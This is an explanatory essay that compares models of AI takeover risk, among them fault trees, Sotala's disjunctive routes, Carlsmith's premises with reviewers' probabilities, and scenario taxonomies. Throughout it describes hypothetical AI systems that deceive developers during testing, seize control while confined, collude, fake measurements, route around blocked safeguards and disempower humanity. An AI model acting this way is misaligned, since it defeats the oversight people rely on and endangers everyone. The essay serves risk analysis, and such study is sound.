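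In the branch on goals, some researchers want developers to prove mathematically, before launch, that the system's goals will stay safe as it improves itself. Others want to use reward and punishment to shape its goals as it grows, somewhat as parents do with children, but this approach requires a slow takeoff. A third category covers any other approach. Each approach can fail because nobody attempts it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else happens, and each failure can occur before or during takeoff. That makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 endpoints. A separate arrow connects efforts to encourage safety research to each endpoint. For instance, it may be fairly easy to persuade developers to attempt a proof before takeoff, but once takeoff has begun there may be no time to fix a flawed theory.

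Three of the conditions have no branches below them, and all three are disputed. Some researchers have suggested that a sufficiently intelligent system would become cooperative by itself, but Steve Omohundro argued that even a goal like playing chess well could lead a system to hoard the world's resources. Bostrom thinks nothing could deter a superintelligence that already had a decisive strategic advantage.

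### Why ASI-PATH gives no overall probability

Barrett and Baum don't estimate the probability of the top event or anything below it. Many of the inputs are so uncertain that estimating them rigorously would take much more research. They consider estimating these probabilities an important next step, and say that the uncertainty calls for care but shouldn't prevent an attempt.

In places, Barrett and Baum don't know which gate to draw, so better estimates of the inputs would not be enough. In an alternative version of the goals branch, they list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, including safe goals, stable goals and openness to later training. They join these with a gate labelled "AND/OR?". If any one measure is enough to keep the system safe, all four have to fail before there is a problem, but if the system needs all four, a single failure is enough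 to cause one.

Suppose each of the four measures has an independent 30% chance of failing. If one working measure is enough, the chance of a problem is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If all four have to work, it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each version of the gate. Equal weights would give about 38%, which is far from the result of either version. Here, learning which gate is right would be far more useful than learning whether the 30% should be 25% or 35%.

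The model's scope is also narrow. It has catch-all "other" branches for the failing measures and the types of seed AI, but not for the six conditions at the top. Sable, which beats humanity before its intelligence explosion, doesn't fit in the tree, and neither does Critch's production web.

### Sotala's many routes

Kaj Sotala set out to cover more of these possibilities in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018). He accepts the criticism that a detailed takeover story is unlikely to come true, but replies that the usual one, in which a laboratory builds an AI system that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world, is only one of many. "Disjunctive" means that A or B or C could happen, and any one of them could be enough for a disaster.

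A system needs what Sotala calls crucial capabilities, but it doesn't have to be superintelligent. He concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. How good the system has to be at these depends on the world's defences. Human-level intelligence can be enough in the wrong position, since whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war. The chapter he is summarising, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, adds that such capabilities could appear at any level from near-term narrow AI to full superintelligence.

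An AI system may not have to escape, either. Its developers might release it to make money or keep up with competitors, because they trust it, or because they think releasing it is right. Criminals or terrorists might also release one, as might a dying person with little to lose. A system could also have effective control while it is still officially confined. Sotala imagines an AI adviser that has never been wrong, so no employee wants to risk their job by going against it. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gains much of its power this way.

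Finally, a system might act before it could win. Sotala defines a major strategic advantage as a lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning serious worldwide damage and at least ten million deaths. This is much less than the decisive advantage in Bostrom's account. Sotala argues that rivalry between AI systems could make an early attempt reasonable. As an invented example, suppose a system has a 10% chance of success now and would have a 60% chance in two years, but there is a 90% chance that a rival system will strike first and ruin its plans. Waiting then gives it only a 6% chance (10% × 60%), so it does better to strike now. Cotra's Alex, which faces no such rival, learns to be patient.

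In "the wars of the desperate AIs", one of Sotala's four example scenarios, many weak systems rebel, expecting to lose, and do terrible damage before people contain them. This would not be a takeover, but it could make one easier by disrupting the institutions that people need to control later systems.

Sotala's summary gives no probabilities, but the "or" formula shows how his argument could change an estimate. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. So even if a critic showed that each route is unlikely, disaster could still be likely.

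However, the routes probably aren't independent. Suppose all ten need a misaligned AI system, there is a 20% chance that developers build one, and each route would then have an independent 50% chance of success. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now just under 20%, because none can succeed without a misaligned system. The first two routes alone give 15%, so the other eight add less than 5 percentage points. Sotala's list is therefore a better reason to worry about what happens once a dangerous system exists than about whether one will exist.

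His categories also overlap. In an earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) lists four ways for AI systems to gain a decisive advantage and notes that they are not mutually exclusive. For example, a system that had gradually gained a great deal of power could later find a way to make itself far more powerful.

### A map of the disagreements

Tree diagrams are poorly suited to questions that affect several branches. The speed of takeoff, for example, affects whether developers can correct a system's goals, whether rivals can keep up, and whether people have time to respond. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to connect such questions in a single map. The project built on Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of some of the main disagreements about AI risk.

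Each node in the map is a disputed question or a possible outcome. An arrow from one node to another means that learning about the first should change our estimate of the second, even if the first doesn't cause the second. One chain begins with the question of whether advanced AI systems will act as agents with goals. If they will, they are more likely to try to modify themselves or design successors. If they can, a very fast takeoff becomes more plausible, and so does a catastrophe in which one system gains a decisive strategic advantage.

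Other parts of the map cover analogies such as human evolution, the technical paths to advanced AI, inner misalignment, and which safety research might help. The map's outcomes include both sudden takeovers and a gradual loss of control, so it covers Bostrom's stories as well as Christiano's. Two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and 40% could use the map to trace the source of their disagreement, and might find that they disagree only about takeoff speed.

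The team built the map in software that could also accept probabilities, and planned to ask experts for estimates and use them to calculate the chance of each outcome. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, one of the project's posts, explains that this was difficult because experts used the same words for different things. Experts asked when advanced AI would arrive could be answering different questions. The team therefore started with an exercise in which people sort cards with AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices. When the post appeared, the team had tried this among themselves but not yet with outside experts.

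It was also unclear who counted as an expert. For example, people who already worry that training will produce systems with goals of their own understand that question best, but asking only them would bias the answer. The post calls long-term forecasts in such a disputed field "extremely unreliable" and proposes adding doubts about the forecasts, the experts and the model itself as inputs. It also says the map might be more valuable than any numbers.

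Later work from the project did produce numbers, but from a much smaller model based on Joe Carlsmith's premises. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports that two experts often give very different answers to the same question, such as 15% and 80%. Averaging those to 47.5% would hide the disagreement, so the model can also show the range of expert opinion. The modellers warn against counting the arguments for a conclusion, because different arguments often share assumptions, just as Sotala's routes overlap.

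They defend the approach with an example from California, where environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and others had argued for decades about how to decommission offshore oil platforms. After modellers introduced a shared model, 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on a plan. The case is encouraging, but the platforms already existed and people broadly knew the options for them, whereas disputes about AI start with what the terms mean.

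### Dependence

Most current models of AI risk assume that their inputs are independent, and Jackson and colleagues say this is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. Dependence lowered the total risk from Sotala's ten routes, but it makes layers of protection more likely to all fail. If three safeguards each have an independent 10% chance of failing, all three fail 0.1% of the time. If instead a system that beats one safeguard has an 80% chance of beating the next, the figure rises to 6.4%.

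Correcting for this takes a lot of information. Five inputs have 10 pairs that might be related, ten inputs have 45, and the 30 endpoints in ASI-PATH's branch on goals have 435. One recent proposal uses Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how the chance of each event depends on the events feeding into it. But an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 conditional probabilities, one for each combination of causes. A standard network also can't contain loops, which makes it awkward to model AI systems that improve AI systems. Modellers can get around this by repeating the variables for each period of time, but that requires still more inputs.

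### Missing branches

If a model includes only some of the routes to a disaster, its estimate of the total risk will probably be too low. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk. A lower bound can help to compare safety measures, but it can't show that a system is safe enough. However, if the modeller leaves out a safeguard that would have worked, the estimate will be too high.

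*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, tries to make omissions less likely. Assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect, rather than starting from well-known scenarios. They ask how both competence and incompetence could cause harm, tracing the causes forwards from the system and backwards from the damage. They then give the risk a broad level rather than an exact probability. Because nobody knows which scenarios are most likely, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) uses a varied set, including loss of control, to test how well crisis plans would work.

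Both approaches should catch some routes to takeover that a list of famous stories would miss, but neither can show that it has found every route. Jackson and colleagues think showing this is especially hard for loss of control, which has no historical precedent. Cybersecurity has MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of the steps attackers use, but nothing equivalent exists for loss of control.

### Adversaries who adapt

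Unlike a leaking pipe, an AI system that wanted to take over would look for the weakest safeguard. In the earlier example, the system had a 10% chance of escaping by breaking into the network and a 20% chance of escaping by persuading an employee. If the developers completely blocked the second route, the total calculated with the formula would fall from 28% to 10%. But the system might put the effort it would have spent on persuasion into breaking into the network, and raise its chance there to, say, 18%. The total would then fall only from 28% to 18%, a cut of 10 percentage points instead of the 18 expected from the formula.

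Jackson and colleagues point out that most current models describe one likely attack against one fixed defence. Modellers could add each side's responses, or simulate attackers and defenders as they react to one another, but both options require many more estimates. Modellers could instead keep their models simple and replace them often, but workshop participants doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep up.

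Most of the numerical work so far concerns people who misuse AI. Murray and colleagues (2025) proposed a method that splits the risk into how often attacks begin, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage follows. The starting level of risk comes from historical data, and experts estimate how much AI would change it. They give ranges instead of single figures, and a computer draws thousands of random values from those ranges to estimate the likely spread of damage. A companion paper applies the method to cyberattacks, for which at least some historical data exist.

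A reader of this work asked whether asking experts directly for the total annual risk would be more accurate. Krys, one of the modellers, replied that narrower questions had worked better in their workshops. He treated whether the answers can be reliably combined into a total as a separate question, and the examples of dependence above show why it is one.

Some modellers also ask AI systems to stand in for experts, because suitable people are scarce and expensive. Jackson and colleagues consider it circular to use such systems to estimate their own dangers. The problem is worst for estimates of takeover risk, since a system like Agent-4 would have a reason to give a low one.

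Jackson and colleagues favour building several models with different structures and comparing them, as climate scientists do. Two models might give different estimates of the total risk but rank two safety measures in the same order, which may be all that a decision requires. That shared ranking is more credible if the modellers worked from different sources, because models built from the same few scenarios could all be missing the same branch.

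## How likely is takeover when the argument is split into premises?

Barrett and Baum left the probabilities in their tree for later research. Joe Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated probabilities for a simpler, six-premise argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he made public in April 2021. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, then multiplied these to get about a 5% chance that misaligned, power-seeking AI systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He chose that year because he and many of his readers could expect to be alive then.

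The argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap in capability or a single dominant system, so it covers Christiano's second story as well as Bostrom's. It leaves out catastrophes in which AI systems don't seek power, and those in which people misuse obedient systems.

### Which systems Carlsmith means

Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An advanced system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. A planning system makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world. A strategically aware system can use its model to predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it gained more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off.

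AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans its moves but models nothing beyond the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't count as a planner unless it chose its words to promote some objective. Carlsmith also mentions forest fires, an example he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. A fire meets many proposed definitions of an agent because it brings about a certain kind of result quite reliably, but it has no plan. He thinks muddled ideas about agency are one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead people.

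An APS system doesn't have to be superintelligent, and it can consist of many smaller systems working together. Carlsmith deliberately chose a low threshold, so some APS systems might not be very threatening. The low threshold makes the first premise easier to satisfy and the later ones harder.

### The six premises

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Chance that all premises so far hold |
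|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
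| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first five premises together describe a takeover, so the implied chance of one is 5.4%.

The first figure is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress. His main doubt about the second premise is that companies might automate most work with collections of specialised systems that don't plan. In his sense of the word, there can be an incentive to make something dangerous even if nobody wants the danger. For example, if people will buy tables and manufacturers can only make flammable ones, there is an incentive to make flammable tables.

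On the third premise, Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build a system that could be trusted in every conceivable situation. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and developers can limit its abilities, monitor it and restrict how far ahead its goals reach. He also thought testing would expose many dangerous systems unless they deceived their developers, and he wasn't sure how common that would be. Cotra argued a year later that ordinary training would encourage such deception, which would be a reason to raise the estimate for this premise.

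A trillion dollars is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected a good number of warning shots before damage on that scale, and he expected there to be strong motives to prevent it. He also expected less responsible developers to take risks and put pressure on everyone else to do the same.

The sixth premise depends partly on ethics. Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI systems may ultimately be right, but that people should make that choice, fully informed, before AI systems force it on them.

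### How far the total can move

Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on the 5%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he entered low-end and high-end figures for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%.

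The overall probability is this unstable because errors in the premises multiply. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, six at 80% give 26%, and six at 60% give less than 5%. Two people could both call every premise "likely" and still differ by a factor of ten on the probability of the conclusion.

Greater confidence in some premises would also raise the total more than greater confidence in others. If Carlsmith became certain of the sixth premise, his total would rise only from 5.1% to 5.4%, whereas certainty about both the third and the fifth would raise it to 32%. Any single premise, however, could bring the total close to zero if its probability were close to zero.

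The premises don't cover some catastrophes, such as those in which a developer releases a dangerous system by accident or builds one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios of this kind, so the product is best read as a lower bound on his estimate.

### Where the reviewers parted

Open Philanthropy asked people to review the draft and give their own probabilities for the premises. It told them in its *Alignment report reviewer questions* that it preferred even rough probabilities to words like "plausible" or "significant risk".

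Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report agreed to have their comments published. Their overall estimates range from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares). The median is a little under 3%, but the reviewers were not a random sample of experts, and their reasons are more useful than the median. The table compares Carlsmith's figures with those of Thorstad; Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who later worked together on *AI 2027*; the researcher Ben Garfinkel; the philosopher David Wallace; and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team.

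| | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment is harder | 4. $1 trillion of damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
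| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The largest relative differences are in the third premise, on how difficult alignment is, and the fifth, on whether serious damage would grow into disempowerment.

Wallace and the engineer both estimated 2%, but for almost opposite reasons. Wallace mainly doubted that anyone could build APS systems by 2070. He suspected that building such a system would first require understanding its goals quite well. The engineer thought that APS systems would probably be built and be hard to align, but that people would learn from early failures before the damage reached a trillion dollars.

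These two reviewers should therefore react very differently to AI progress. If developers build APS systems, Wallace's figures for the remaining premises imply a risk of about 17%, the engineer's imply about 2.5%, and Carlsmith's imply 8%. The overall figures are all several years old and can't be compared with today's estimates without checking how much doubts about timing lowered each one.

Two other reviewers questioned whether losing power would be so bad. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the last premise a probability of only 50%, because he expected AI systems that escaped correction to have values that were only subtly wrong, and possibly better than human ones. Christian Tarsney thought it plausible that in some of these scenarios people should have given the systems power anyway. Ben Levinstein, whose overall estimate was 12%, wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned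 and misaligned systems, and to the possibility that people would hand over power voluntarily.

### What the superforecasters thought

Most of the named reviewers already worked on AI risk or related questions in philosophy. To get another view, Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, for a review by superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction. The superforecasters first made their estimates alone, then challenged one another's reasoning on a shared platform. They last updated their forecasts in May 2023.

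Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than he had to the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%) and much lower ones to the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). Their overall estimate was 1%.

Multiplying the superforecasters' figures one premise at a time gives 42% after three premises, twice Carlsmith's 21%. The product falls to about 10% after four, not far below his 13.5%, and to 0.5% after five, compared with his 5.4%. So the superforecasters thought it nearly as likely as he did that power-seeking AI systems would do a trillion dollars of damage, but only about a tenth as likely that such systems would disempower humanity.

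In answer to separate questions, they put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40% and, if AGI arrives by then, the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%. They may therefore be optimistic about 2070 partly because they expect a catastrophe to take longer. Similarly, when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together people who were concerned about AI risk and people who were sceptical, the two groups disagreed less about longer periods. The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's most important open questions were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking.

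Carlsmith became somewhat more sceptical of his own view but didn't move far towards the superforecasters. He hadn't found their written arguments very persuasive, and their record on questions about the distant future is less proven. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people considering the risk lower than he does. He saw little reason to defer to forecasters on the sixth premise, since it is largely a question of ethics. That is reasonable, but the sixth premise explains only a small part of the difference. Even with his 95% for that premise, the superforecasters' other figures would give an overall probability of only 0.5%.

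### Could people recover from a trillion dollars of damage?

Carlsmith gave several reasons to think they could. After a serious incident, companies might recall products, governments might pass laws or sign treaties, and researchers might change their methods. High-profile nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build far less nuclear power, and people have avoided human cloning mainly for ethical reasons.

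He also described how recovery could fail. AI capabilities might rise too quickly for people to learn from each incident, competition might put careful developers at a disadvantage, or misaligned systems might wait for some other crisis, as in Christiano's second story.

Soares was much more pessimistic, for two reasons he gave in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thought few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone, so a warning shot of that size would probably never come. If one did come, he expected people to fail to act on it. He argued that Covid-19 had been a warning about pandemics that did ten trillion dollars of damage, and governments still hadn't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous.

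Carlsmith found the Covid example fairly compelling but imagined a different kind of incident, in which a rogue AI system crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon, and people regain control only by turning off the internet and destroying huge numbers of computers. He would expect this to lead to bans on research and threats of war against countries that broke them. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but thought an AI system was very unlikely to fail so conveniently.

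Soares's first reason matters more for the calculation. If very few systems fall between the two levels of capability, the fifth premise is true in most worlds where the fourth is true. Carlsmith was sympathetic to this and said he had been considering changing the fifth premise to reflect it.

### Does splitting an argument make the answer too low?

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as its main example of what can go wrong when an argument is split into stages. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at 2%. By late March Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures for the two remaining stages would have implied at most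 25%.

Silver's multiplication was correct, and a low probability in August may have been reasonable. The problem was that a candidate who has won the first four contests is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances in the last two should be higher. Yudkowsky argues in *The multiple stage fallacy* that even people who know this find it hard to adjust their estimates enough when they only imagine the early stages coming true.

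Multiplying the premises' probabilities as if they were independent can greatly understate the risk. Suppose the world is equally likely to be badly or well prepared for AI. If it is badly prepared, each of six premises independently has a 90% chance of being true, and if it is well prepared, each has a 30% chance. Before we know which world we are in, each premise is 60% likely, and multiplying six of these probabilities together gives less than 5%. The correct answer is about 27%, because nearly all of the risk comes from the badly prepared world, where the product is 53%. If the first five premises have come true, we are almost certainly in that world, and the sixth is about 90% likely.

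Soares applied this objection to Carlsmith. He argued that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each step, their estimates drift towards 50%. Six steps at 50% each give about 1.6%, and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method.

Carlsmith anticipated some of this and included a version with three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. The agreement isn't much of a check, since he chose the figures to be consistent with his longer version and admitted he was used to thinking in terms of six premises. Soares's figures for the short version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. His quick estimates for all six premises gave 69%.

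Kokotajlo, who also worried about this fallacy, gave an overall estimate of 65%, though his six figures multiply to 44%. The superforecasters' direct estimate of 1% is about five times the product of their six figures, 0.2%. Some of that difference may be statistical, because the median of many people's totals doesn't have to equal the product of their medians. These comparisons suggest that the number of steps can affect the answer, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap between Soares and Carlsmith. In the short version, they disagree about AI itself, as Soares considers it 95% likely that alignment will be the harder path and Carlsmith considers it 35% likely.

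### Which side has to list the steps?

Soares's second complaint was that Carlsmith lists things that must all go wrong, so people survive if any one of them goes right. Someone could instead list things that must all go right. As an illustration, Soares suggested that survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research community that takes the problem seriously. With chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival would be only 22.5%.

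Carlsmith replied that people might survive even if not all three conditions hold. If they still have a 50% chance when at least one condition is missing, their overall chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 61%. A list of requirements, whether for survival or for disaster, can be misleading if some of the items aren't really required.

He also argued that some claims do depend on many things. For example, a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you deserves a very low probability, and the best way to see why is to split it up. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that leaving a claim whole can hide how much has to happen for it to be true. He thought his own premises were close to the minimum for almost any story in which power-seeking AI causes a catastrophe.

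Splitting an argument can also raise the estimate. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that listing many alternative ways for something to happen can make an unlikely event seem almost certain, because people tend to find a moderate probability reasonable for each one. Sotala's routes to catastrophe are open to this objection, just as Carlsmith's premises are open to Soares's.

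The best protection is probably to name whatever connects the premises and estimate it separately. Carlsmith suggested two candidates, a very fast takeoff and general incompetence in society's response. Estimating each premise once for a fast takeoff and once for a slow one would double the number of estimates, but nobody would have to imagine a chain of surprises and guess how much they would have learned from it.

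### Are the premises too generous?

Other critics think Carlsmith grants too much. Thorstad gave the third premise a probability of 0.1%, so his total could not exceed 0.1% even if he were certain of the other five. He wanted a clearer account of planning and a positive argument that AI systems would find power useful for their goals. He also doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent.

Garfinkel was sceptical of Carlsmith's version of the standard claim about power-seeking, and wary of relying on the idea that AI systems have objectives at all. He thought developers might find it easy to select systems that don't seek power, even if the claim is right in theory. He also distrusted the comparison with human evolution, which people often use to argue that training will produce unintended goals.

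Dividing the third premise makes it easier to see where these objections apply. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses claims close to Carlsmith's but separates two questions he combines, namely whether capable AI systems will develop misaligned goals and whether they will seek power to achieve them. A reader could accept that AI systems will develop misaligned goals and still agree with Thorstad about power-seeking.

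Carlsmith accepts that the case is incomplete. He sees a real chance that the picture of AI systems as rational planners is misguided, and he has a sense that such specific visions of the future are usually wrong. He also notes that most of the people he discusses these questions with are already worried about them. But he thinks companies will want systems that can plan, because planning is useful for many tasks, and that systems might learn to plan even if nobody intends it. This is a good argument against giving the second premise a very low probability. It gives less support to the third, because a system can plan well without having any reason to take power from people.

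### Agency, motivation and incentives

Carlsmith returned to that gap in a 2025 essay on when to worry about AI power-seeking. It is not enough, Carlsmith now argues, to say that an AI system has some incentive to seek power, and he thinks he left this idea too vague in some of his earlier work. He sets out three groups of conditions for a system to "go rogue", meaning that it seeks power in ways its developers didn't intend:

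- Agency. The system can make plans, its plans actually drive its behaviour, and it sticks to them long enough to carry them out. It also considers plans that involve going rogue.
- Motivation. The system cares at least a little about the consequences of its actions, over a long enough period to gain power and use it. A system that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes may not have time to benefit from stealing more computing power.
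- Incentives. Taking everything into account, going rogue looks better to the system than its best alternative.

He illustrates the third group with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She has about a 50% chance of getting away with it, and would then have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

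In simplified form, she steals if:

P(success) × (value of the money − cost to her conscience) + P(failure) × value of failure > value of her honest life

This resembles the condition for Cotra's Alex, with a term added for scruples about the method. Suppose the money is worth 100 to her, failure is worth 0 and her honest life is worth 40. If she has no scruples and a 50% chance of success, the theft is worth 50 to her, so she goes ahead. If her scruples about lying and stealing reduce the value of success by 30, the theft is worth 35, so she stays honest. Even without scruples, she would stay honest if better security cut her chance of success to 30%.

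Carlsmith calls the first kind of remedy motivation control and the second option control. He thinks people who work on alignment have focused too much on the extremes of building systems that anyone could trust with unlimited power and building safeguards that would hold against the worst possible motives. Societies usually prevent crime with a mixture of both kinds of control, such as teaching children that stealing is wrong and locking doors.

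He expects AI systems to meet the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, by default. Companies want AI systems that can run a project or help a business grow for five years, and he thinks existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions. He is much less sure about incentives, even for superintelligent systems.

The classic argument avoids this uncertainty by assuming that a superintelligence could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Failure is then so unlikely that fear of it hardly matters. Scruples matter less too, because the system can probably find a route that doesn't violate them. To choose takeover, it only has to slightly prefer a world it controls to its best alternative. If the employee were certain to succeed and could steal in a way that didn't trouble her conscience, she would compare 100 with 40 and take the money.

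Without that assumption, a system's satisfaction with its situation, its scruples and its chances of success all affect whether it would try to take over, and developers can influence all three. Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to avoid giving one system such an overwhelming advantage. If AI development continues unabated, he expects it to be much harder to avoid a broader condition he calls global vulnerability, in which people keep power only because AI systems choose not to take it or because active efforts to restrict those systems succeed.

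## Which assumptions separate the scenarios?

Carlsmith's six premises could come true inside one laboratory or across a whole economy. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still imagine different events that call for different precautions. In September 2021, Clarke and Martin compared seven of the best-known takeover scenarios to find where they differ. They sorted the scenarios by what happens in them, then used a follow-up post to identify the assumptions about people and technology that each one requires. They warn that they are interpreting other people's scenarios and could have some of them wrong.

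Three variables are enough to tell the seven apart:

- Speed: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, much faster than past progress would suggest.
- Number: whether one system takes over or many do.
- Misalignment: whether it is outer (a bad training objective) or inner (a goal picked up in training).

The table combines these with three variables from the follow-up.

| Scenario | Speed | Systems | Misalignment | Competitive pressure | Ability needed to take over | Hackability |
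|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden superintelligence (Bostrom) | Sudden | One | Outer or inner | Hardly matters after release | Can win from almost nothing | Irrelevant, as there is no time for fixes |
| Flash economy (Critch) | Sudden | Many | Outer | Enough to get the systems released | Can win from a strong position | Perhaps fairly high, but there is little time |
| Measurable goals (Christiano) | Gradual | Many | Outer | Quite strong | None, as people hand over control | Moderate |
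| Colluding factory (Christiano) | Gradual | Many | Outer | Somewhat strong | Can win from a strong position | Lower |
| Production web (Critch) | Gradual | Many | Outer | Very strong | Can win from a strong position | Moderate or lower |
| Influence-seekers (Christiano) | Gradual | Many | Inner | Strong | Can win after a crisis has weakened people | Low |
| Gradual single winner (Kokotajlo) | Gradual | One | Outer or inner | A race between projects | Can beat rival AI systems too, with a leading project's resources | Too low for the leader's fixes to work |

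If each of the first three variables has two values, there are eight combinations, and the seven stories cover all but one. The missing combination is many systems that suddenly become superintelligent with goals they picked up in training.

If a single superintelligence emerges suddenly, the type of misalignment makes little difference, because the system seeks power and wins either way. Clarke and Martin suggest a possible exception for a system with a goal people can understand, such as maximum production, which might be open to bargaining or blackmail early on because people could threaten that goal.

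### How far the objectives miss

Three of the gradual stories involve outer misalignment, but some of their objectives are worse than others. Clarke and Martin compare an objective to a window through which the AI system views the world during training. The window might show human ratings, camera feeds, crime figures and unemployment rates, and the system learns to make the view look good. If the window is wide and detailed, the easiest way may be to make the world good, at least until the system becomes very capable.

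The story of measurable goals has the widest range of measures. Clarke and Martin guess that the AI systems in it have a roughly even chance of leaving some people alone, because killing everyone would be hard to hide from so many measures. The colluding factory story has a narrower range, so AI systems can fake the measurements sooner. In the production web story, the measures cover little more than output. Human extinction is then the only likely result, since keeping people alive uses resources that could go into production.

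A narrower window also allows more accidents, because training doesn't penalise harms it can't detect. These accidents could serve as warning shots, so the scenario needs stronger competitive pressure to explain why people carry on regardless.

The two posts disagree about how much competitive pressure the colluding factory story involves. According to the first, the pressure has to be somewhat higher than in the story of measurable goals, or AI progress somewhat faster, because there are more warnings to ignore. The follow-up puts the pressure lower, because people cooperate on so many repairs. The follow-up fits the story better, since Christiano deliberately made the society in it more competent than he expected.

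Influence-seeking systems with inner misalignment could take over even earlier because they don't have to keep any measure looking good. They only need to be sure that people can't regain control.

### What fast and slow stories have to explain

The main difference is that slow scenarios assume stronger competitive pressure and fast ones assume more capable systems. In a fast scenario, people have almost no time to respond once the system escapes. Its writer has to explain how one system could defeat everyone from a weak starting position, but not why people tolerated it for years.

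In a slow scenario, companies use misaligned systems for years, patch them, and in some versions go through a series of accidents. The writer has to explain why nobody stops using them. But by the time the systems turn against people, they already run factories, finance and perhaps armies, so they need less ability to win.

The scenarios also depend on different human decisions. In the sudden-superintelligence scenario, someone has to build the system and perhaps release it. In most of the slow scenarios, people also have to automate much of the economy and then respond inadequately to warning signs. A scenario that requires many separate mistakes is less plausible than one in which people's choices at most stages don't change the outcome.

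The follow-up gives several reasons to expect strong pressure. AI systems would bring profits and military advantages, and those who benefited could use their wealth to weaken regulation. Investors expecting future profits might make the developers rich even before the systems had done much. The situation could also be truly ambiguous, with most of what people measure improving.

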